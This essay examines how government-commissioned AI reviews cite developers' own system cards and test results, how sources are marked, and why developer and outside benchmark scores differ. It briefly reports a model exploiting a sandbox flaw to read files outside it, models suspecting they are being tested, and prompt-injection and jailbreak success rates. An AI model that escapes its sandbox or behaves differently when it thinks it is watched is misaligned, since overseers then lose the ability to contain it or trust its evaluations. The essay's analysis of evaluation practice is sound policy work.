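# AI developers' own test results as evidence in government-commissioned reviews

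## What do AI developers report about their own models, and why do government reviews use it?

A commissioned review is a report that one or more governments ask experts to write, with the experts controlling its content. Britain's Stern Review on the economics of climate change is an example. Since 2023 governments have also commissioned reviews of general-purpose AI, meaning models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which write text and software, answer scientific questions and carry out tasks on a computer. Sources are a problem for these reviews because a few companies build the most capable models, run many of the tests on them before release, and write the documents that report the results.

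### Two reviews and their sources

The *International AI Safety Report* originated at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where world leaders mandated a shared evidence base on advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and Turing Award winner, chairs it. The first edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, provide the secretariat. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) state that the writing team had full discretion over the content. The report makes no policy recommendations. Eighteen industry organisations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, reviewed the second edition,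 and the writers decided which comments to accept.

In September 2024, the month he vetoed the state AI safety bill SB 1047, California Governor Gavin Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for a report on how the state should govern generative AI. A draft followed in March 2025, and the final version came out on 17 June 2025. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sets out principles for legislators without arguing for or against any particular bill.

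The two reviews share people and evidence. Bengio commented on the California draft, Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer later joined the writing group of the second international edition, and the California team based its account of AI capabilities and risks directly on the first edition. Agreement between the two reviews is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between independent teams would be.

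Both also draw on what developers publish. Bommasani and colleagues argue that evidence of some severe risks had grown since the veto, including the risk that models could help novices with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They draw much of their support from company documents from early 2025. OpenAI rated one of its models a medium risk for such weapons, Anthropic warned that its next model might well need stronger safeguards, and Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks.

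### What a system card contains

Most of these statements come from system cards, the documents that developers publish with their models to describe tests, risks and safeguards. Some companies call them model cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, is more than 200 pages long. Fable and Mythos have the same weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) but different levels of safeguards. Fable is available to the public, while Mythos, which will help with more tasks in biology and cybersecurity, is available only to people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted.

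A large part of the card covers capability tests, which measure what the model can do. Some cover ordinary uses, such as software engineering, mathematics and legal work. Others cover dangerous abilities, such as exploiting flaws in software or solving biology problems relevant to weapons. For these, a developer usually wants to test the model without its safeguards, because a refusal would hide the underlying ability. Anthropic therefore tests Mythos and, in places, a "helpful-only" version built without safety restrictions. The card's summary describes Mythos as having "more permissive safeguards", but the chapter on method describes a model with none. An outsider would need to know which description is correct to reconstruct the test conditions.

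Safeguard tests measure how well a model's protections hold. Anthropic sent the model harmful requests, both singly and in longer conversations, and probed the automatic filters that block dangerous exchanges. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had. For Fable, Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a way of getting round the safeguards).

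Anthropic uses such results to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Its safety framework, a published policy stating which capabilities call for which safeguards, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could substitute for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and it released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

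Deciding what a test result means takes judgment. In a simulated covert influence campaign, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to show differences between strong models and because the targets were simulated people. Those objections are reasonable, but Anthropic also set the threshold, ran the test and interpreted the score itself.

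In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator thezvi makes a related complaint about the card for the model's successor, released in November 2026. He agrees that the successor falls short of CB-2 but asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold. He rejects the company's decision on a different threshold, for the acceleration of AI research. He cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that AI was speeding up such research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9 and perhaps as much as 3. That estimate refers to another internal model of roughly similar strength, so it does not settle the matter.

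Cards differ a good deal from company to company. *Claude Opus 4.5* (thezvi) contrasts Anthropic's card of about 150 pages with Google's brief overview for Gemini 3 Pro, though both companies named tests without giving the results. *GPT 5.5* (thezvi) calls OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 "stingy" beside Anthropic's. Some material appears outside the cards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company published in redacted form in August, also covers unreleased models.

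Developers disclose the least about what happens once a model is in use. Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on what they disclose. The average score was 47% for risks, 31% for measures against those risks and 15% for the model's effects after release. A reviewer who works from system cards will therefore know much more about how models perform in tests than about any harm they cause in use.

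### Who runs the tests

In first-party evaluation, the developer tests its own model. In second-party evaluation, a contractor hired by the developer tests it, and in third-party evaluation, a body with no commercial or contractual tie to the developer does. Anthropic says it ran most of the evaluations in its September card in-house. Bommasani and colleagues see three advantages in third parties: thousands of people are willing to do the work, they bring backgrounds that company teams lack, and they have no stake in the developer's business.

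Real arrangements do not always fit these categories. When METR (2026) examined Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, it worked under an agreement with Anthropic but took no payment. It had 10 business days of access through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model, and used five tasks to test the model's capabilities. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. This was not strictly a third-party evaluation, because METR worked under an agreement and Anthropic could edit the summary, but METR was not an ordinary contractor either, because it was unpaid.

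For a government reader, the terms of outside testing matter more than the label "external". Bommasani and colleagues want the public to know how long outside testers had, how deep their access went, whether the developer paid them and whether it restricted what they could disclose. METR's note covers much of this, while the executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 gives less detail. The summary describes external testing as "consistent" with the company's own conclusion on AI research. METR cautions that it did not set out to verify compliance with any specific threshold. The two statements are compatible, but a reviewer who copied only Anthropic's would credit METR with a check it did not make.

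Outside testers also find problems. A partner testing Mythos 5.1 saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed-off environment it was supposed to work in, and read files outside it. Anthropic disclosed the incident in the model's card and rated its severity as low.

### Why outsiders often cannot repeat a test

Even a very open company would have reason to keep some of its tests private. To learn whether a model can help with weapons development, testers may have to prompt it to do some of the work, as Bengio and colleagues point out, and publishing those questions with good answers would be dangerous. Publishing harmless questions also causes a problem, because later models can learn the answers in training, and their scores then no longer measure ability. A company can instead share its private questions with testers it trusts.

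Independent researchers also cannot afford to rebuild a leading model to see how a particular training decision affected it. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing such a model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and find that these costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Testing a finished model costs far less, but some of the tests that matter most to governments need people as well as computers. One exercise in the November card, which thezvi quotes, had 16 participants in a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and 16 in one about rare earths, plus graders to assess their submissions.

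The developer largely decides who can test which version of a model. The company may test several snapshots from training, with and without safeguards, while the public gets only one version, with safeguards on. This difference can spoil an outsider's attempt to replicate the company's results in ways that are easy to miss. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that when Fable 5.2 blocks a biology request, Anthropic serves an answer from a different model, Opus 5. An outsider who ran a biology test on Fable could therefore be partly scoring Opus.

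No company can responsibly give everyone a model without safeguards, but it can give one to selected testers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations in biomedical research and cybersecurity to apply for the less restricted version. Invited testers can still receive a different model from the one the company sells. According to the card, as thezvi reports it, the early version that METR examined before the November release was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic put on sale. Testing a stronger version is cautious when the aim is to rule out a danger, but METR's scores then describe a model that nobody can buy. Leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything they sell, as Bengio and colleagues note. Outsiders can examine those systems only by invitation.

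Companies also withdraw older models. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 ten weeks after Fable 5.1, and at that pace a model can be gone before an academic study of it is finished. Outsiders cannot repeat a test once a company has withdrawn the model, unless it published the weights. The company could keep old versions available to researchers, at some expense.

Other barriers come only from company policy. Many developers' terms of service forbid safety research, so people who look for flaws risk account bans or even legal action, according to Bommasani and colleagues. Withholding the result of a named test is also a choice, unless the result would help an attacker.

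Several of these obstacles can apply to a single published figure. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 on 1,829 software vulnerabilities that were already public, and Help Net Security reports that the model rediscovered 89.6% of them, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled. To repeat the comparison, an outsider would need permission to use Mythos, a version of Opus 5.5 that ordinary customers do not get, the exact list of vulnerabilities, and the tools and instructions that Anthropic gave the models.

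### What a review loses without this evidence

Both reviews cite company documents, without limiting themselves to findings that outsiders have reproduced. Bengio and colleagues mark these documents with an asterisk, and Bommasani and colleagues call for third-party assessment alongside them.

Excluding developers' own results would have left large gaps. Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests, and much of this never becomes public. Bengio and colleagues list among the main developments of 2025 that several companies decided to add safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices with biological weapons. They also list the use of AI in cyberattacks by criminals and state-linked groups, citing security analyses by AI companies. Only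 the companies see the traffic on their own services.

Timing also matters, because a government may have to decide while the technology is moving faster than research on its effects. The first international edition named this the "evidence dilemma". If the government acts early on weak evidence, its measures may prove useless or even harmful, and they may be hard to undo. If it waits for strong evidence, society may be unprepared, and after a sudden jump in capability it may be too late to reduce the risk at all. Bommasani and colleagues quote the passage as a reason for policies that generate evidence, such as disclosure rules and access for researchers.

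Developers' results ease the dilemma because they come early, often on the day of release. Reviews take longer to produce, so the models they describe are soon out of date. The second international edition covers evidence published before December 2025, and its examples of language systems include Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. By the following September, Anthropic was publishing the card for Mythos 5.1. A review that also waited for independent replication would have described even older models. Early results can be wrong, though, and using them requires the government to trust developers more.

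The California report gives a historical example of what governments miss when they lack a company's internal findings. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future global warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83%, while the company told the public that such projections were speculative. Bommasani and colleagues add that they do not attribute the same motives to AI companies. The example supports obtaining companies' internal research, but not relying on what they choose to publish.

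Developers' internal evidence may also become harder to replace. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did, Help Net Security reports, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use, whoever runs the test. To compensate, Anthropic uses monitoring during training, transcripts of its staff using the model, and studies of the model's internal workings, along with external testing. Outsiders can do the external testing, but they need the company's records or access to the model's weights for the rest.

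## How do official reviews mark and word evidence that comes from developers?

The international report by Bengio and colleagues and the California report by Bommasani and colleagues use several of the same company documents. The international report puts an asterisk beside the number of every source it classes as coming from industry. The California report uses no such symbol, so readers depend on the wording of each sentence to learn who produced a result.

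### The asterisk rule

Bengio and colleagues use an asterisk to mark each "industry-affiliated reference", which they define as a paper that a for-profit AI company published, or one for which more than half the authors are affiliated with such a company. In practice they count system cards, web pages and policy announcements as papers. The asterisk appears both in the reference list and in the text, so OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, source number 7, has one wherever they cite it. The definition is at the start of the reference list, on page 157, but the first asterisks appear in a table near the start of chapter 1, so someone who reads only the chapters could easily miss what the symbol means.

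The same project used a slightly different rule three months earlier. Between full editions it publishes Key Updates, which are shorter reports on particular topics. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, gave the reason in his foreword to the first of them, published in October: the field moves too quickly for a single yearly report. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Second Key Update*, which followed in November, gave a source an asterisk if an AI company had published it, or if at least 50% of the authors of a preprint worked for a for-profit AI company. (A preprint is a paper that its authors release before peer review.)

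A preprint with exactly half its authors from companies would therefore have had an asterisk in November but not in February. The November authorship test also covered only preprints, so it excluded journal papers by company scientists. The February wording has no such exception.

The February reference list nevertheless looks as though the exception still applied. In the section on biological and chemical risks, Bengio and colleagues cite a *Nature* paper on AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and a *Science* paper on AlphaMissense, which predicts the effects of mutations. Scientists at Google DeepMind wrote nearly all of both papers, yet neither has an asterisk. Google DeepMind's report on AlphaProteo, a protein-design system, does have one, and that report appeared on the company's own website. Counting the two journal papers would raise the section's total of industry sources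 from 18 to 20. Neither paper matters much to the section's findings about weapons, but they show that a source without an asterisk is not necessarily independent.

The rule also leaves the Frontier Model Forum's publications without an asterisk, presumably because the Forum is not itself a for-profit AI company. Bengio and colleagues themselves describe it as an AI industry consortium. One of its publications is the only source for a passage on "information hazards", meaning information that could do harm if shared. The passage does not name the Forum, although AI companies have an obvious interest in how much they are expected to publish about their tests.

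Even where the writers apply the rule consistently, an asterisk shows only affiliation, so a university team funded by a company grant gets none. Whether a text gets an asterisk can also depend on who publishes it. METR's summary of its tests on Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had the right to edit, would get an asterisk as part of Anthropic's system card but not as a METR publication.

The asterisk does not show whether anyone else could repeat the result. It marks both the technical report on Qwen3, whose weights anyone can download, and the system card for GPT-5, whose weights OpenAI has not released. Nor does it show that a source favours the industry, since the paper *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* also has one.

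The marked sources vary just as widely in quality. Those in the biological section include model cards, company policy announcements, an experiment by OpenAI and preprints about AI systems that assist scientists. Near the end of the section, Bengio and colleagues warn that results on biological and chemical risks come with varying levels of detail and that companies withhold some results. But the warning covers the evidence as a whole, so it does not help a reader tell a well-documented test from a poorly documented one.

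### Biological and chemical risks, source by source

The section on biological and chemical risks cites 81 different sources, 18 of which have an asterisk. By that count, industry supplied 22% of the sources. Counting every citation, including those in boxes and figures, raises the share to about a third (39 of 116), because the section cites each company document more often, on average, than each of the other sources. It cites an Anthropic document on Claude Opus 4 eight times and no other source more than four times.

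The two groups of sources also support different parts of the argument. Most of those without an asterisk deal with the practical obstacles to making a weapon, specialised AI tools for biology, the screening of DNA orders, disease surveillance or laboratory safety. The company documents mostly cover general-purpose models and what they can do for a would-be attacker. A government deciding whether to regulate those models would probably read that part of the section most closely.

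Several claims in that part have only company sources. The Anthropic document is the only source for two of them. The first is that novices can find relevant information and put it in context faster with a model than with internet searches alone. The second is the strongest claim about uplift, the extra help that people get from a model. It says that models without safeguards gave substantial help, compared with internet access alone, on tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon.

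Bengio and colleagues attribute this result to "a recently published real-world uplift study". They do not name Anthropic in the sentence, so without the asterisk a reader could reasonably assume that the study was by university researchers.

The section's chart of model performance also takes all its data from industry documents, namely two OpenAI system cards, a Google model card and the same Anthropic document. It plots the best score any AI system had reached by each date on tests resembling tasks in biological and chemical weapons development, with the experts' score set at 100%. According to the caption, the best models now "approach or exceed" expert performance on a range of tests. The section's opening bullet points state, without a source, that AI systems "match or exceed" experts on many tests. This is a stronger claim, because a model can approach the experts' level and still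 fall short of it.

If the 18 industry sources marked with an asterisk were removed, the section would lose its chart, but readers would still have good reason to believe the chart's main message, that models know a great deal of relevant biology. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions from outside the companies, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting laboratory protocols. Another unmarked source reports that models outperform experts on difficult biology tests.

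The claim about novices would lose much more of its support without the marked sources. Besides the Anthropic result, the section cites two earlier uplift studies, one by OpenAI and one by RAND, a research organisation, and only the RAND study would be left. Bengio and colleagues report that both studies found little or no effect, with results that were generally not statistically significant, and that both had small samples and have aged quickly. The section's heading describes the evidence on uplift as "mixed", but a government could not tell from the figure of 22% that it is mixed largely because of one company document.

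A citation bracket that contains both kinds of source can also look more balanced than it is. Later in the section, Bengio and colleagues cite three sources for the statement that models can give substantially more help with weapons development than the internet alone. Two have asterisks, and the third is the Virology Capabilities Test, which compares models with experts. It did not measure whether people do better with a model than with a search engine, so it does not directly support the comparison with the internet. Bengio and colleagues do say that larger studies need to confirm the results.

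Industry sources are not always self-serving. The statement that companies have paid less attention to chemical risks than to biological ones also rests on company documents alone, but it describes a gap in the companies' own testing, so the sources' affiliation is little reason to doubt it.

### From system card to summary

Few ministers will read the biological section or its references. They are more likely to read the report's opening pages, where Bengio and colleagues summarise both the main developments since the previous edition and the whole report. Both summaries mention the safeguards that developers added in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models might help novices with biological weapons. The claim comes from documents by three companies, whose positions were not identical.

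A box in the biological section sets out three developers' positions. As a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as having "High capability", while acknowledging that it lacked "definitive evidence". Anthropic had not found definitive evidence that Claude Opus 4 had reached the relevant threshold, but could not rule out that further testing would find it. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off an early-warning alert for chemical and biological risk. These judgements are related, but each company made its own under its own safety framework.

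The table follows the claim from the November update through the different parts of the 2026 report.

| Where the claim appears | How the writers describe the developers and the tests | Sources they cite |
|---|---|---|
| November update, introduction | Three leading developers, with names in a footnote, and their "internal" tests | The October update, without an asterisk |
| 2026 report, box on company risk assessments | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, each separately | Company documents, all with asterisks |
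| 2026 report, main text of the section | "Several major AI developers" | Five company documents, all with asterisks |
| 2026 report, bullet points opening the section | "Major AI developers" | None |
| 2026 report, "Key developments" | "Multiple AI companies"; "pre-deployment testing" by unnamed testers | None |
| 2026 report, executive summary | "Multiple developers" | None |

Every version keeps the central hedge, "could not rule out". None turns it into a claim that the models can help novices build weapons, which would have been the most damaging change. The executive summary and the page of key developments cite no sources for any of their claims, from industry or elsewhere, so the loss of the asterisks is also less suspicious than it may look.

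The opening pages omit that three companies made three different judgements, and in one place they also omit who did the testing. The executive summary says that developers "could not exclude" the danger, so a careful reader can infer that the judgement was theirs. "Key developments" says that the companies acted after "pre-deployment testing could not rule out" the danger. Since government institutes also test models before release, a reader could easily think that one of them had reached this conclusion. Writing "the companies' own testing" would have made clear who did it.

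The smaller qualifications vary between sections with no obvious pattern. In "Key developments" the worry is that models could "meaningfully" help novices, but in the executive summary it is that they could "assist" them. Omitting "meaningfully" matters because almost any source of scientific information could assist a novice to some degree. According to the introduction, the developers were unable to "confidently" rule the possibility out. None of these differences is serious alone, but officials who quote different versions may be making slightly different claims.

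The November update was clearer than the 2026 report about who had done the tests. In the update, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the developers' internal testing could not rule out misuse, and that the developers "reported adopting" stronger protections. The 2026 report states as fact that the companies released their models with additional safeguards. The November wording is better because it separates what the companies said they had done from what anyone else had confirmed.

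The November update's citation for its claim about testing is weaker, however. Bengio and colleagues cite the October update, which many of the same people wrote. That update has no asterisk because it is not a company publication, although the claim concerns tests done inside the companies. The next sentence cites the three companies' cards, with asterisks, as sources for the new protections. A reader who judged the claim about testing by its own citation would take it for an independent finding.

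The same thing can happen when one review cites another. The California team bases its account of capabilities and risks on the January 2025 international report, which it lists as a single source. To find any company documents behind a particular passage, a reader has to open the international report and then follow its citations.

Writers can also attribute evidence in the sentence itself, without an asterisk. In "Key developments", Bengio and colleagues write that "security analyses by AI companies indicate" that attackers are using AI tools. This is good practice because readers learn where the evidence comes from without opening the reference list. In the executive summary, which follows directly, they write that criminal groups and state-associated attackers "are actively using" AI in their operations, dropping both the mention of companies and the cautious verb "indicate". Evidence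 from outside industry might justify the firmer wording, but in the chapter's table of cyber threats, every quotation about data theft or the development of attacks comes from a source with an asterisk.

Similarly, the November update charts the success rates of prompt injection attacks, in which someone hides instructions in the material that a model reads to get round its safeguards. The rates have been falling slightly, but attackers who get ten tries still succeed about half the time. Bengio and colleagues describe these figures as "reported by AI developers" in both the text and the caption, but on the update's page of highlights they write only that the rates are "declining" and that "tests show" the attacks still work.

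The phrase "Reported by AI developers" is a little vague for this chart, because it could mean that each company reported on its own model. According to the note beneath the chart, the figures come from one industry-affiliated paper, cited in an Anthropic document. The chart compares Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A reader might well want to know that the comparison appeared in a document by one of the companies being compared, and can't learn that from an asterisk or a general reference to developers.

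### Naming the company instead

Bommasani and colleagues discuss recent evidence in a short section on what had changed since the governor vetoed SB 1047. They introduce the company documents with the sentence "Frontier AI companies' own reporting reveals concerning capability jumps across threat categories." The words "own reporting" are clearer than an asterisk because readers don't have to look up what they mean. The next sentences name OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in turn, usually with the document and its date.

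The quotations also show that Anthropic's warning about stronger safeguards ("substantial probability") and Google's warning about cyberattacks ("in the next few months") were forecasts about later models. With only a number and an asterisk, readers would have to find the documents to learn this.

The attribution is clear, but the opening sentence is not accurate. "Reveals" treats the companies' reports as established fact, and "jumps" implies a comparison between older and newer models. The evidence that follows is a risk rating of Medium, a forecast about a future model, a decision to add safeguards and an early warning. The report does not give OpenAI's previous rating, so the reader cannot tell whether it had risen. The paragraph also suggests that evidence had grown since the March draft of the California report, but two of the documents date from late February 2025, so they can only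 show growth since the veto in September 2024.

Paraphrasing developers' claims can also introduce errors. Bommasani and colleagues write that Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the safeguards "were not needed". Taken literally, this reverses the company's position, which was that the safeguards might be needed. It is surely a slip, and most readers will work out the meaning, but it shows how easily writers can get a double negative wrong when they restate it. Such errors matter because the claim that developers could not rule something out is one of the most important in both reviews.

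The attribution becomes less reliable in the next paragraph. Bommasani and colleagues write that Claude Opus 4 "has demonstrated" abilities that include helping users to source nuclear-grade uranium. The only source is Anthropic's system card, and the sentence gives no sign that the company is reporting on its own model. Readers could easily mistake the product's name for an attribution, and might even think that real customers had received this help.

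Readers can also mistake an independent finding for a developer's claim. The same paragraph includes the statement that OpenAI's o3 outperforms 94% of expert virologists. This result comes from the Virology Capabilities Test and is one of the few independent findings in the section, but it looks like another of OpenAI's claims about itself because it appears among quotations from the company's system cards. The international report attributes the same result to "one study" and gives it no asterisk, so a reader who knows the rule can see that it did not come from OpenAI.

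The California reference list only partly shows which sources come from developers. It lists system cards under company names, so anyone who looks up the source for the uranium claim will find Anthropic. It lists works by individuals under their own names, without their employers. The section cites an essay by Dario Amodei, for example, but the reference does not say that he runs Anthropic. The section also cites *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, whose authors came mostly from Google DeepMind and Google.

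Under the international report's February rule, seven of the ten numbered sources in the California section on changes since the veto would carry an asterisk. Five are system cards or model cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the other two are works by Amodei and the Google DeepMind team. The result is very different from that in the international report's own biological section, though the comparison is rough because the California section covers a few months of news in little more than a page. Bommasani and colleagues later describe their additions to the introduction as including "new empirical evidence for frontier AI risks", but a reader of that phrase would probably not expect most of the sources to come from the companies concerned.

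A named source with a date and a quotation gives readers something to assess, but the writer has to remember to supply these details every time, and Bommasani and colleagues did not. Readers learn very little about a source from an asterisk, but it still marks the source when the surrounding sentence is careless, as with the anonymous "uplift study" in the international report. That report's box on company risk assessments is the best treatment of company evidence in either review, because Bengio and colleagues name each developer, quote or closely paraphrase its position and keep the asterisks. The box is only four short paragraphs long, so the same treatment is practical for the few company claims important enough to reach an executive summary.

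## Why can the same model get different scores from its developer and from outsiders?

An asterisk or a company's name shows who produced a score, but not how. A developer and an outside tester can honestly report very different scores for what looks like the same model on what looks like the same test, because each has to choose details that the test's name doesn't specify. In two cases from 2026, a single outside tester got widely different scores for one model just by changing those details.

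### From a test to a published score

Developers can choose which version of a model to test, while outsiders usually have only the one on sale. Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, retries and computing time. Much of this depends on the harness (some writers call it a scaffold), the software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions during a test.

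These choices matter little for simple tests. In a newsletter post on why benchmarking is hard, Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own tests of new models, looked at GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. Testing programs word its instructions differently and use different default randomness settings. When Epoch AI tried various prompts and settings on one of OpenAI's open-weight models, the average scores stayed between 74% and 80%. With 198 questions, the standard error of a single score in that range is about three percentage points, so chance could explain the spread. Developers' reported scores on GPQA-Diamond also match those from independent runs.

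Harnesses matter much more when the model has to work through a long task. In SWE-bench Verified, the model has to fix 500 problems in real software. Changing only the harness altered GPT-5's score by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, by up to 15%. On tau-bench, in which the model deals with a simulated user, the developer MiniMax reported that its model's score differed by 23 percentage points between two ways of connecting to the model.

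Outsiders' scores can also be wrong, so an outsider's lower score is not necessarily more accurate than the developer's. Epoch AI ran several open-weight models through the cloud companies that host them and found cut-off answers, time-outs and rejected requests. It counted technical errors as failures in that experiment. One host did not receive the setting that controls how long a model reasons, so OpenAI's model performed the same at all three levels of that setting. Faults like these mostly lower scores, and they are most common with new models, the ones governments most want to know about.

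Two scores on the same test can also come from different sets of questions. OpenAI ran o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure issues. Leaving out the other 23 could have changed a score by at most 4.6 percentage points, which is tolerable if readers know about the omission.

Retries can have a far larger effect. A model with a 10% chance of solving each problem on any one attempt will score about 10% on average. If it gets credit for a problem whenever at least one of eight attempts succeeds, it will score about 57%, because 1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.57. A developer can also take the most common answer from many attempts, or publish the best of several complete runs. Each of these measures can be reasonable, but a percentage alone does not show which one the developer chose.

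### o3 and FrontierMath

The o3 dispute began on 20 December 2024, when OpenAI unveiled the model and announced a record score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI had introduced FrontierMath the month before, and more than 60 mathematicians had helped to write it, according to The Decoder. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in a livestream that every other model on offer scored below 2%. He said OpenAI could get over 25% with o3 "in aggressive test-time compute settings", as BusinessGhana reported in a reprint from TechCrunch. Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while answering, so Chen did state one important condition of the result.

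OpenAI had also given a lower score. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, pointed out that the announcements of o3 and the smaller o3-mini each contained two figures, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. He did not know what produced the higher figures, but suggested some combination of extreme amounts of computing, tools, scaffolding and majority voting among answers. He was fairly sure that the public could not get such performance from the model.

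OpenAI's funding of the benchmark also became public on the day of the announcement. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It also had the solutions, except those for a holdout set of 50, which Epoch AI was still finalising. OpenAI would get only the questions for that set. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

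Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November, and OpenAI agreed ahead of the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who contributed did not know about the arrangement, although the contract allowed Epoch AI to tell them that an AI company was sponsoring the work.

OpenAI may not have trained o3 on the solutions it had, but outsiders had to take the company's word for that, at least until Epoch AI could test the model on the holdout problems. A score is weaker evidence when the developer owns the questions and has the answers than when it has seen neither.

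The o3 results reached governments within weeks. Writing on the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) had ended on 5 December, so Bengio, its chair, added a note before publication in January. He wrote that OpenAI had shared "early test results" indicating that o3 performed much better than any previous model on some of the field's hardest tests. A chart beside the text included FrontierMath, and its caption warned that o3 had benefited from improved scaffolding and more computation. Daggers next to several of the report's key findings, including the one on the pace of future progress, directed readers to the note.

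Bengio named OpenAI, said the results were early and noted that there was no public information about o3's real-world abilities. Neither his text nor the caption mentioned that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, a fact public since December, or that the company had announced two scores. His main inference, that progress might stay fast or even accelerate, has held up well. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath.

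At least one official took the 25% at face value. An employee of the European AI Office, writing in a personal capacity in *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, recalled being "really freaked out" by it, but decided once o3-mini was available that this had been an overreaction. That smaller model showed a similar gap, with OpenAI reporting 32% and Epoch AI measuring 11%.

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and on 18 April Epoch AI published its own result, about 10%. According to BusinessGhana, Epoch AI thought OpenAI might have used a more powerful scaffold, more computing power or a different version of the problem set, with 180 problems instead of 290. The model had changed as well. Crouse (2025) noted in *OpenAI's o3* that the December figure came from a prerelease version. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs other AI benchmarks, also said the released o3 was a different model from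 the one it had tested.

So many things differed at once that outsiders cannot work out how much each contributed to the gap. The change of questions is unlikely to explain all of it. If the 290 problems included the earlier 180, o3 solved at least 45 of the 290 in December, but the released model solved only about 29.

The lower of OpenAI's two December figures was close to Epoch AI's, so the gap does not show that OpenAI made up its score. OpenAI got the higher figure by running o3 with a great deal of computing, while Epoch AI's result was much closer to what a customer would get. A government has good reason to look at the higher figure if it wants to know how fast the technology is moving or what a well-funded attacker might achieve, but the lower one is more useful for judging the product on sale.

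In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues argue that the public may take pre-release tests as assurances of safety, and so needs to know how rigorous and independent those tests were. They cite the o3 case as a reason to set firm norms for such tests in critical safety areas. But they wrongly describe the case as a pre-deployment assessment "by Epoch". OpenAI ran the December test itself, and Epoch AI's result came out after the release.

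The disclosures that Bommasani and colleagues want about the terms of outside tests might have revealed OpenAI's funding sooner, but they would not have explained why one o3 score was 25% and the other 10%. To understand the difference, readers needed to know the computing budget, the harness, the version of the model and the list of problems.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC Prize later published a much cleaner comparison. Its benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. Scores depend on how many actions the model needs compared with people.

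OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The company investigated and published its findings in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record of play once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used "compaction", which replaces a long history with a summary. Sol's score on the benchmark's public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while its output fell to about a sixth of what it had been.

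OpenAI's complaint was reasonable, because its products use both features. ARC Prize also had a reason for its plain harness, since a common set-up makes it easier to compare different companies' models. OpenAI then recommended that people comparing models rely on tests that use its preferred settings, which favour its own scores.

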